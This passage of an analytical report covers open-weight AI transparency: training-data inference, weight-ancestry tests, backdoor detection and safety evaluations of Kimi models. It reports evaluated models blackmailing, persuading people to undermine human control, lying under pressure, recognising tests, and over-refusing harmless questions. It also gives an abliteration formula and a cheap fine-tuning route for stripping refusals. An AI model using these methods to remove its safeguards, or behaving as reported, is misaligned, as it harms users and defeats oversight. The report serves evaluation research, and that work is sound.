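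Figures from a hosted service would still be a poor guide to private use. The rate of misuse on Moonshot's service may well be lower than elsewhere, because people who want to avoid filters or monitoring have a good reason to download the weights instead. Other hosts could provide some of the missing information. Companies that share revenue from K3 will presumably have to tell Moonshot how much they earn, and the same agreements could require them to report serious incidents. For private copies, a developer has to rely on victims, researchers and the police, who may not know which model was involved. A legal duty to report incidents can cover only those the developer hears about.

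## What can outsiders learn from the weights when the documents are silent?

A model's weights contain traces of its training data and of any earlier model the developer started from. Outsiders have used these traces to show that gpt-oss was trained on certain phrases, and to argue that a Huawei model reuses weights from one of Alibaba's. Such methods are much better at confirming a specific suspicion than at producing a list of what a developer left out.

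### Tokens that training barely touched

A model stores one row of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and looks up that row whenever the token appears in the input. Training text normally changes a row only if it contains the token. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If a token never appears, its row e does nothing but shrink:

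eₙ = (1 − ηλ)ⁿ · e₀

Here n is the number of steps, η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. A very short row therefore probably belongs to a token that was missing from the training text.

Finke, in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025), measured the length of every row in gpt-oss. About 936 of the 200,000 or so rows had a length near 2, while the longest exceeded 200. Nearly all the short ones belong to reserved special tokens or to bytes that ordinary text doesn't contain. In principle, one could calculate the number of training steps from their length, but this requires the learning rate, the decay and the starting length, which OpenAI hasn't published.

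Many of the long rows belong to Chinese phrases from gambling and pornographic websites, or to words in Abkhaz, Armenian and other languages that are rare online. A phrase gets its own token if it is common in the text used to build the tokenizer. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss*, the tokenizer extends an older one from GPT-4o, so this finding doesn't show that gpt-oss itself trained on these phrases or words.

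Finke therefore asked the models to translate 50 of the Chinese tokens, four times each. A model receives a token as an index number, not as characters, so it has to learn the meaning from text that uses the token. Of the 49 tokens in the published results, gpt-oss-120b translated 10 correctly in all four attempts and 26 in none. Finke also used the open weights to choose tokens to try on GPT-5, a closed model with the same vocabulary, and it recognized some of them too. When Finke asked it to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a Malayalam word for "people".

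A consistently correct translation is close to proof that the phrase was in the training data, but it doesn't show where the phrase came from. The recognized phrases tended to have more search hits on GitHub (a rank correlation of 0.448), where some projects publish lists of phrases for moderators to block, so OpenAI may have trained on such a list and never on the websites. A failed translation only weakly suggests that the phrase was absent, since the model may have seen it too few times to learn it.

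The row lengths are also only a hint. A commenter on Finke's article objected that many things affect them, and that the reasoning about weight decay fails if the model uses the same matrix to read tokens and to choose its output. The gpt-oss files contain separate matrices for the two, so the second objection doesn't apply, but OpenAI hasn't said what kind of weight decay it used.

### Was this text in the training set?

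Researchers call this question membership inference. The simplest test uses the model's average loss on a text x of n tokens:

ℓ(x) = −(1/n) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

A model usually predicts text from its training data a little better than other text, so a low loss on a passage suggests that the passage was in the training data. This test requires the probability of each token, which anyone with the weights can compute but many hosted services don't return.

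Some text is easy to predict even if the model has never seen it. In 2023, Weijia Shi and colleagues tried to correct for this by scoring each text only on its least likely tokens, because unfamiliar text tends to contain a few very surprising words. Their method achieved an average AUC of about 0.72 on Wikipedia articles written before and after the models' training. AUC is the chance that the method rates a text from the training set as more likely to be training data than a text from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

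That result probably overstated how well the method works. Articles about later events differ from older ones in their names and dates, so a test can tell them apart without detecting whether the model was trained on them. In 2024, Michael Duan and colleagues tested several methods on Pythia, a family of models with public training data, using training and non-training texts from the same sources. Most methods did barely better than chance. The same year, Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr showed that on several popular benchmarks, a classifier that didn't use the model could beat the published methods.

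A stronger attack trains many reference models, some with the text and some without, and checks which group the suspect model resembles. Jamie Hayes and colleagues tried this in 2025 on models with up to a billion parameters, and the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Nobody outside Moonshot could do it properly for Kimi K3, because it would require training comparable models on similar data.

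Membership inference gives probabilistic and usually weak evidence that a text was in the training set. Suppose a test flags 20% of the texts that were in the set and 5% of those that weren't. If one in ten of the suspected texts was in the set, a flagged text has only a 31% chance of being one of them.

Recovering memorized text gives much firmer evidence when it works. In 2025, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues gave open-weight models 50 tokens from a book and multiplied together the probabilities of the next 50. For 42% of the first Harry Potter book, Llama 3.1 70B had more than a 50% chance of continuing word for word. That takes an average probability of at least 98.6% per token:

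0.5^(1/50) ≈ 0.986

A model doesn't predict ordinary prose that well unless it was trained on it, so the passages were almost certainly in the training data. Meta could still have picked up some of them from quotations on the web.

However, the method fails on most books. The same model had memorized only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers suing Meta over its use of their books. A model's failure to reproduce a book is therefore very weak evidence that the book was absent from its training data.

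### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. It presented the model as its own work, trained on its own Ascend chips. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub accusing Huawei of starting from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, alleged that Huawei had "upcycled" the Qwen model, which means copying parts of an ordinary model to make the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, then training it further.

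The test takes the standard deviation of the numbers in each attention matrix, layer by layer, which gives one curve for each type of matrix (query, key, value and output). After rescaling, the two models' curves had correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927, while most other pairs of models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves also stayed similar in a known case of upcycling, where Alibaba had turned one of its own small models into a mixture of experts.

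Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July, saying its model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab acknowledged using open-source code, which it said it had licensed and labelled properly, and HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub (The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*). A model can share code with another and still be trained from scratch. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under Apache 2.0, which permits reuse with attribution, so the dispute was about whether Huawei had given proper credit and whether it had trained the model entirely on Ascend chips.

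HonestAGI's evidence was fairly weak on its own. Its measure reduces billions of weights to a few numbers per layer, which form curves across the layers. Neighboring layers tend to have similar values, so the curves contain far fewer independent data points than they seem to, and two curves that both rise towards the last layers will correlate whatever the cause. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, later tested the measure on a larger collection of models. Models known to share a base all scored high, but the scores of independently trained models overlapped with those of different-sized models from one series. A high score is therefore some evidence of copying, but doesn't establish it.

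### A stronger test of ancestry

Two models that start from different random numbers end up with different internal coordinates, even if they learn similar things. Zhang (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, a paper from Tsinghua University, uses this fact. The method takes the tokens that two vocabularies share and finds the rotation U that best maps one model's embeddings onto the other's. For unrelated models, U looks random. If one model descends from the other, each coordinate in the first usually matches a single coordinate in the second, so U is close to a permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and column. The score is

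c = Tr(P Uᵀ)

A perfect match scores n, the number of coordinates. The probability that unrelated models would score at least c is roughly at most

p ≤ n! · e^(−c²/2)

The factor n! allows for the search through every possible permutation. With 5,120 coordinates, chance alone should almost never produce a score above about 280. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, which share 101,486 tokens, scored 3,862. Zhang reports these probabilities for several pairs:

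| Models | Relationship | Probability if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version | Post-training | 10^−3,630,043 |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | Further pre-training | 10^−1,384,545 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B | Smaller model cut from the larger | 10^−6,918 |
| Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B | Disputed | 10^−3,222,373 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B | Independent | No significant match |
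| DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 | Independent | No significant match |

Exponents like these aren't reliable as literal probabilities, because the formula assumes perfect arithmetic and a perfectly random rotation. Developers train models with rounded numbers, and Zhang's results changed by about 1% depending on the precision of the calculation. Zhang accepts that the true probabilities are much larger, though still tiny. But even half of Pangu's score would be nearly seven times what chance could plausibly produce.

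Similar training data doesn't explain the match either. Zhang trained four small models, using two sets of random starting numbers and two datasets. Models with the same starting numbers matched even when their data differed, but sharing only the data did not produce a match. Two companies are very unlikely to have started from the same numbers by accident.

The result is about as close to proof as a statistical test can get that the two models share weights, and it is very hard to reconcile with Huawei's denial. The test doesn't show which model came first, so Zhang relies on the release dates for that. Qwen2.5-14B came out about nine months before Pangu. Huawei could answer the charge by letting an auditor examine copies of the model saved early in training, which would show whether the run began with random weights.

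Other ancestry tests also look reliable. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AWM*, correctly classified all 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models, taking less than 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card. But even with no false alarms in 90 pairs, the true false-alarm rate could be about 3%, so an accusation of copying should rest on more than one method. Zhang also suggests that a copier could hide the match through further training with a high learning rate, especially on the embeddings.

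The test found no sign that Moonshot had started Kimi K2 from DeepSeek's weights, even though K2's design closely resembles DeepSeek-V3's. Anyone could run the same test on K3 and K3.1 Pro to check whether K3.1 Pro is based on K3. The comparison would need only the embeddings, which take up about 2.3 GB per model at 16 bits. But no test of this kind can settle whether Moonshot distilled Claude, because a model trained on another's answers doesn't inherit its weights.

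### Looking inside a running model

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Users of a text-only service never see them, but researchers who have the weights can record them, change them during a run and see how the answer changes.

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations h to detect some property of the text or answer. In its most basic form it computes

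P(lie) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w and b are learned from labelled examples. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained somewhat larger probes to detect lies by four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They gave the probes the reply text first, then the token probabilities, then the hidden layers one at a time, starting from the output. Access to one hidden layer made a crucial difference, while further layers added little. More examples and larger probes helped modestly. On kinds of lie that the probes hadn't trained on, more access sometimes made the results worse.

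A probe therefore gives a probability that is reliable only for situations similar to its training examples. It also has to be trained on labelled lies, so it can't reveal a type of deception that nobody has thought of.

Researchers can search more widely with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

h ≈ Σ fᵢ dᵢ, with most of the fᵢ equal to zero

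They then look at the texts that switch each feature on and give it a name. In April 2025, the company Goodfire did this for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model then close to the frontier. It found features for backtracking, when R1 notices a mistake and tries again. It also tried "steering" the model by adding a feature's direction d to the activations:

h ← h + αd

Steering had little effect until R1 had written its usual opening, which restates the user's question. When Goodfire steered more strongly, R1 sometimes returned to its normal behavior before becoming incoherent. A customer with text-only access could not have run either experiment. Steering is a better test than probing of whether a feature influences behavior, because researchers change the feature and observe the result. A feature's name is still the researchers' interpretation of what it represents.

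*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites R1 as a release that made independent safety research on a near-frontier model possible. Such research is useful for checking documentation mostly when it finds something. If a developer denies that a model has a hidden goal, researchers can refute the denial by finding one, but failing to find one does not confirm that the developer is right.

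Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which auditors looked for a hidden objective in a model. A team with access to the weights and training data found it, but a team limited to the hosted service did not. This result probably overstates what people can learn from an ordinary open-weight release, which doesn't include the training data.

Backdoors, hidden rules that apply only in rare circumstances, are especially hard to find by chatting with a model. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) reports a test in which a language model looked for them using a one-page summary of how further training had changed the weights. The reviewer missed seven of the poisoned updates and flagged twelve clean ones. In five of the misses, only 4% of the training examples were poisoned, and just one or two rows of the summary showed the rule. Several of the false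 alarms recurred when the researchers changed the reviewer's instructions, so repeating the review wouldn't remove them, and a flag is only a hint about where to look. The method also needs the weights from before and after the update, but a developer that publishes only its finished model doesn't provide both.

### What the weights cannot reveal

Nobody can work out a company's total spending from the weights. They are the result of one training run, and the files would be identical whether the company reached them on its first attempt or after twenty failures. They also contain no information about salaries or the price of the data.

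Filtered data is almost as hard to study. Testers can find that a model shows little knowledge of a dangerous subject, but the developer may have removed the material, never collected it, or trained the model to hide what it knows. Teaching the model the subject and timing how fast it learns gives a hint, since a model should recover hidden knowledge quickly. But this test doesn't show how much text a filter removed or by what rule. Casper and colleagues note that model cards often leave out the amount of data filtered and the computing power used to filter it. These omissions make it hard to explain why filtering dangerous biology worked well in some experiments while one attempt at filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective.

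Outsiders can also run a safety test that a developer didn't report. They will learn how the model performs, but not whether the developer ran the same test before release, got a bad result and left it out. They also can't test versions the developer kept private.

The weights contain no evidence of why a company released them. It may have wanted to help researchers, win customers or undercut a rival, and it may have overruled its own safety staff. That evidence has to come from internal records or people who took part in the decision. Lawsuits sometimes make such records public. Filings in the authors' case against Meta, for example, included employees' messages about using pirated books.

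## What have independent safety evaluations found, and what limited them?

Outside testers have found that recent open-weight models are several months behind the best closed models at hacking and are generally willing to attempt it when asked. Most of these tests measured the models as released, so they don't show what an attacker could get the same models to do with further training. For Kimi K3, government testers could run only some of their usual tests.

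### Kimi K2.5

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 without a safety evaluation. In April, Yong, Mahajan and colleagues published *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026). They tested the model in conversation and as an agent with tools, and compared it with the closed models GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

K2.5 had similar dual-use knowledge to the closed models but refused far fewer requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It did well on security tasks, though it didn't seem able to match the best models at finding and exploiting new flaws on its own. The researchers also reported worrying results on sabotage and on the model's tendency to copy itself, but no sign that it pursued harmful long-term goals. K2.5 censored a narrow range of political topics, mostly in Chinese.

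They also tested whether further training could remove K2.5's refusals. With less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of work, an expert cut the model's refusal rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, from 100% to 5%. The original refusals would therefore deter a casual user but not a small group with some technical skill.

Yong and colleagues call their findings preliminary. A refusal rate can't measure how much practical help a model gives. A model that answers questions about weapons may still give little practical help to someone who lacks materials and laboratory experience.

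In late 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tested Kimi K2 Thinking for censorship and hacking ability. CAISI found that the model's answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. On the hacking test Cybench, the model scored 40.0%, well behind GPT-5's 73.5%.

### The government test of Kimi K3

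CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a joint assessment of K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after its launch and four days before Moonshot released the weights. The assessment covered only hacking. The averages for closed models cover the most capable American ones. Shen (2026) notes in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the testers didn't name those models.

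| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in arbitrary code execution | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in a simulated attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench without ever achieving arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any program on the target, because the benchmark gives partial credit. Each task supplies a vulnerable version of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw. The model then builds the most powerful exploit it can. Each task has 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program up to full control, for a total of 656. K3's score corresponds to about 211 of them.

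K3 achieved full control in none of the 41 tasks, but it might still do so on a few such tasks in a hundred. If its true success rate were p, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)⁴¹, which falls below 5% only when p is above about 7%.

K3's 32% is not comparable to the 33.3% that Moonshot reported for it on an internal exploit test, because Moonshot counted a task as solved only if the target ran code of the model's choosing. The nearest equivalent on ExploitBench is the 0 of 41, which suggests that Moonshot's targets were much easier than V8, though Moonshot also allowed three attempts per task.

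The simulated attack, called The Last Ones, takes place on a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models completed it in six and seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from 0.3% to 45%. The averages are also hard to interpret because, as TechInformed points out, some steps take more work than others, so reaching step 17 of 32 doesn't mean that K3 did half the work.

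UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it access. The simulated network used in the test had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately included an attack route. K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting the attacks.

### What the hosting arrangement ruled out

UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their hacking tests, "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they don't explain further. At that point only Moonshot could run K3, and a government tester has good reason not to send private test questions through a developer's servers, where the developer could read and train on them. That may be why the assessment relied heavily on public material.

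The restriction made K3's overall hacking score less certain. CAISI combines results from many tests with a method from educational testing, which gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

The method estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then scales them so that a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. Other models' scores come from several kinds of hacking task, but K3's comes from ExploitBench alone. If K3 is unusually weak at the browser attacks in ExploitBench, its score will understate its ability at other hacking tasks.

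CAISI could do much more with GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the model, ran it on their own rented servers and avoided Z.ai's service altogether. They covered four areas that the K3 assessment left out or barely touched:

- **Harmful hacking questions.** GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers added a public jailbreak.
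- **Hacking as an agent.** On ten exploit-development tasks with no openly malicious wording, it never refused.
- **Biology.** It answered sensitive questions more often than the American models, and in more detail. The test didn't check whether the answers were correct.
- **Hijacking.** None of 31 public attacks, which hide instructions in emails or documents, took control of it. It resisted custom-made attacks better than other open models but less well than closed American ones.

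The first two results show how much a refusal rate depends on the wording of the prompts. A tester would have called GLM-5.2 fairly safe for cybersecurity after using only the 30 questions, but would have found no safeguards after using only the ten tasks.

No comparable government results for K3 on biology or hijacking are known. AISI said in July that it intended to run its full set of hacking tests on K3 once the weights were public, but no results from those tests are known.

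### Why the scores may understate ability

Evaluators call it under-elicitation when a test fails to draw out everything a model can do. Let u be the ability that a test misses. The gap that evaluators measure between a closed and an open model is then

measured gap = true gap + u(open) − u(closed)

If testers draw out less of the open model's capability than of the comparison model's, they exaggerate the gap between the two. This may happen even when each score is a valid lower limit on what that model can do.

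AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, on 70 short hacking tasks. In The Last Ones, a test involving a long attack, it matched only Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI acknowledges that it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled in the long attack because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of the plan. If it lost track, better software around the model might fix the problem, and an attacker could then close part of the gap without changing the weights.

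Limits on tokens or messages can greatly affect what an evaluation finds, or make no difference. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) reran a test of defensive security work whose official limit is 70 messages. DeepSeek V4-Flash ran out of messages in 12 of 50 attempts at that limit and in none at 250. With the official limit, the test couldn't separate the leading open and closed models, because it penalized models for taking more turns even if their answers were no worse. By contrast, AISI raised the limit on its short tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million and still matched each open model with the same closed one.

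Small changes in set-up also shift the scores. CAISI's own report of 8 July gave GLM-5.2 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9, while the joint assessment two weeks later gave it 24% and didn't explain the change. The shift of about 3 points is too small to overturn K3's 8-point lead over GLM-5.2, but comparing K3's score from the joint assessment with GLM-5.2's earlier score would give a lead of 11 points.

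The choice of tests can matter even more. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, first on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report and then on a set CAISI had fixed in advance, which included private tests. The model was about two months behind the frontier on DeepSeek's benchmarks and about eight months behind on CAISI's. These are estimates of general ability, but a safety evaluation that reused a developer's preferred tests could also make a model look better than it is.

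CAISI and AISI tested the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, which required the developers' help. This reduced u(closed) and is the right way to compare what models can do. But the public can't use those versions, so the 76% average for closed models on ExploitBench comes from versions that few attackers can buy.

### Nobody changed the weights

CAISI had GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers but didn't modify them. It describes its safeguard results as a lower limit on how easily someone could misuse the model, since they cover only misuse through prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, calls for worst-case testing of open-weight models as well.

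Apertus, the fully open Swiss model, shows a cheaper intermediate step. Its developers made "abliterated" copies of each candidate for release and gave outside evaluators access to them. Andy Arditi and colleagues described the technique in 2024. It compares a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, and takes the difference as a direction r, scaled to length 1. Removing that direction from each matrix W that writes to the model's internal state leaves the model largely unable to refuse:

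W ← W − r rᵀ W

*Apertus 1.5* describes an evaluation meant to measure what the model can do, not how well its developers had trained it to refuse. The developers also review every candidate by hand and won't release one that fails. They keep the criteria private because a list of what makes a model useful for malicious work would help malicious users, but they offer the review report on request.

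Abliteration removes a model's refusals without adding knowledge or skills, so it is a weaker test than OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss. Abliterating K3 would have added little to the hacking results, since K3 attempted everything anyway. It would matter more in biology, where refusals can hide a model's capabilities. No known independent evaluation has tested a retrained or abliterated version of K3 or K3.1 Pro.

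### Kimi K3 after the weights came out

One early test did use K3's released weights. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, compared the model on Moonshot's own service with the official weights at Together, an American host. The results differed enormously:

| Test | Moonshot's service, reasoning on | Released weights at Together, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in a staged scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
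| Honesty under pressure | 94% | 51% |
| Attempts to persuade people to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |
| Refusals of harmless questions | 70% | 4% |

Agarwal changed two things at once, since the run at Together had no filter and also had reasoning switched off. The results therefore don't establish that the weights are far more dangerous than the service. Moonshot designed K3 always to reason before it answers, so the second column shows the model in a mode it wasn't built for. A third run, at Together with reasoning on, would have separated the two effects.

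The last row is the clearest example. Most of the harmless questions sent to Moonshot's service came back with an empty reply, which suggests that a filter was responsible rather than the model. Anyone who tested K3 only through that service would have reported that it refuses far too much, while a company that downloaded the weights would have found almost the opposite.

K3's output also identified many of the tests as evaluations. It did so in all 100 records that Agarwal read by hand. Of those records, 42 named the published experiment behind the scenario, and 53 mentioned Anthropic, which ran that experiment. A low rate of blackmail in scenarios that the model identifies as tests is weak evidence of how it would behave in a real office.

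Agarwal did the audit alone and published it without outside review, and its limitations section is blank. Agarwal promises public logs, but K3's answers to individual questions on biology and security knowledge are missing. K3 scored 88.9% on the biology questions, slightly above GPT-4o's 85.0%. These are multiple-choice questions that older models already answer well, so the score is weak evidence about practical danger.

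Other testers have included K3 for comparison. *K2-Horizon* tested it on the same 88 chat-safety tasks and 311 agent tasks as its own models, and used another language model to grade the chat answers. *BixBench3* (2026), which tests agents on computational biology, accessed K3 through Moonshot's service and GLM-5.2 through five different hosts. Because hosts differ, GLM-5.2's result is an average over several slightly different services.

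### Kimi K3.1 Pro catches up with a June model

AISI published its test of K3.1 Pro on 8 December 2026, about five weeks after the weights came out. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with a closed Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks, all with better security than The Last Ones. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the counts:

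| Network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: antivirus on every machine, attacker starts inside | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced: patched machines, attacker starts outside | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy: no known weakness | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

These results show that a downloadable model can sometimes break into a network with ordinary protections, but there were too few attempts to tell which model is better. In July, K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts against a network without those protections. K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, which is within AISI's earlier estimate of the gap between open and closed models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every run it completed, and AISI expects open-weight models to match the current best closed models during 2027.

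Each successful K3.1 Pro attack cost about $42, but an attacker would also pay for failed attempts. If those cost the same, a break-in would cost about $140 on the first network (42 ÷ 0.3) and $420 on the second, which is still very cheap. However, a real attacker would face staff who notice alarms, and each failed attempt would make the next one harder, neither of which the simulations include.

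K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. Moonshot had told the public in October that it had reduced the model's offensive abilities, AsiaOne reported. AISI's results don't contradict this, because Moonshot removed data about exploiting software flaws and AISI didn't test exploit development. But someone who read only the announcement would probably have expected the model to be less capable of attacks than AISI found.

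AISI ran K3.1 Pro through a paid service, as released, so this test doesn't measure the worst case either.

### What evaluators needed from the documents

With better documentation, CAISI would have had less to work out for itself when it evaluated GLM-5.2. It chose the 8-bit version because a listing on the routing service OpenRouter suggested that Z.ai used that version for its own customers. It also found that mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a particular prompt from Z.ai's model card. To check its setup, it reran two of Z.ai's published benchmarks and confirmed that the scores matched. Developers could make this check easier by publishing a few reference questions with expected results, for safety tests as well as mathematics.

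Z.ai had published no results on hacking, hijacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2, so CAISI could not compare its own results with the developer's. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a "safety card" to fill this gap. It would record the size and date of each test, who or what graded it, the jailbreaks tried and the effort needed to get past the safeguards. It would also state whether the developer had repeated the tests after distillation or other late changes to the model, which would have been especially useful for K3.1 Pro.

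### Access, computing power and legal protection

Even with a complete safety card, evaluators would have found K3 expensive to run. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips. Renting them would cost about $3,000 a day at the $2 an hour per chip that DeepSeek once assumed for an older model of chip, and newer chips cost more. Testing through a hosted service is far cheaper. AISI estimates that a full attempt at The Last Ones with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so ten attempts cost less than $500. This difference in cost pushes testers towards hosted models, where they have less control and can't change the weights.

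Retraining K3 in full would take much more hardware. Standard training methods keep about 16 bytes in memory for each parameter, to hold the weight, its latest correction and the optimizer's running averages:

2.8 × 10¹² × 16 bytes ≈ 45 terabytes

That would fill the memory of about 320 H200 chips before any text was processed. Training only a small set of added weights needs far less memory and may be enough to remove refusals. It is less clear whether it would be enough to show how good K3 could become at hacking. A government institute could afford to train all the weights, but few universities could.

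Evaluators who download a model's weights still need some things that only the developer can provide. With a base checkpoint, saved before post-training, they could see whether a dangerous skill came from the general training data or was learned later. With the unfiltered K3.1 Pro checkpoint, they could check whether Moonshot's filtering worked. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that auditors of the most advanced developers should also see training processes, records of decisions and the people who made them, under confidentiality terms like those for financial auditors.

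Access to a model's internals isn't always the most useful thing an evaluator can ask a developer for. Goyal and colleagues found that, for measuring whether a simple model treats two groups differently, asking more questions and using more computing power helped more than seeing its internals. But seeing the internals was decisive for catching a developer that passes off the answer to one question as the answer to another. Evaluators who run the weights on private servers avoid this deception.

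Timing matters most for open weights, because a bad result can change the decision to release them only if it arrives beforehand. Outsiders had access to Apertus before its release. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 came three weeks after the weights, AISI's on K3.1 Pro about five weeks after, and the independent study of K2.5 more than two months after. The K3 assessment appeared four days before the weights, which left little time to respond, and Moonshot had already announced the release date.

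Evaluators can also lose access to the tools they rely on. Agarwal used an OpenAI model to grade answers about biology, and OpenAI revoked the access key over prohibited biological use. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith safety research, provided auditors follow established practices. That protection would help in a case like Agarwal's only if it also stopped companies from revoking auditors' keys.

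## Do open-weight releases disclose more than closed ones?

Open-weight releases disclose more on average, partly because publishing a model's weights also reveals its architecture. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, five open-weight developers averaged about 15 points higher than eight closed ones on a 100-point scale. But IBM and AI21 Labs account for that lead, and the best-known open-weight developers disclosed little more overall than comparable closed ones. The leading closed developers said much more about risks and safeguards.

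### How the Index works

Researchers at Stanford and other American universities have graded AI companies on transparency since 2023. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | Data sources, computing power, cost | 9.2 (27%) |
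| Model | 30 | Architecture, test results, risks | 13.8 (46%) |
| Downstream | 36 | Usage policy, number of users, incident reports | 17.8 (49%) |

Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator separately. They agreed 89.4% of the time and resolved their disagreements by discussion. Companies could then submit corrections, which raised their scores by an average of 9.7 points. A company that ignores the researchers may therefore appear less transparent than it is.

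All indicators count equally, so publishing an organization chart adds as much to a company's total score as publishing the results of risk tests. The total is a rough guide to how much a company discloses, and the scores for each topic are more informative.

The Index also leaves out some of the most open developers. It covers only companies, so it excludes the Allen Institute for AI and the Swiss universities behind Apertus. NVIDIA, which publishes much of its training data, declined to take part, and Z.ai did not reply.

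### Why the average fell from 58 to 40

The average score was 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025, which Wan and colleagues round down to 40. The score fell partly because the indicators became harder to meet. Only 9 of the 100 stayed the same, and 55 were new. In 2024, for example, a company could earn a point with a vague description of what its model can do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

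The list of companies changed too. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page, gives the four newcomers low scores, with 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba, and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney. The nine companies graded in both years averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, but the 2025 test was harder, so the drop is weak evidence that companies in general became less transparent.

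Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and emissions in 2024 but withheld all three in 2025. Stanford CRFM also reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

The Index is also limited because it grades each company on a single flagship model. Mistral's score fell the most, by 37 points, but its flagship changed from the open-weight Mistral 7B in 2024 to the closed Medium 3 in 2025. AI21 Labs switched from a closed model to an open one and still lost 9 points. OpenAI's score of 35 is for its closed model o3 and doesn't cover gpt-oss.

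No 2026 edition is known. Wan and colleagues published their paper in a journal that year, but it covers the 2025 scores, so Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 have no score.

### The gap between open and closed developers

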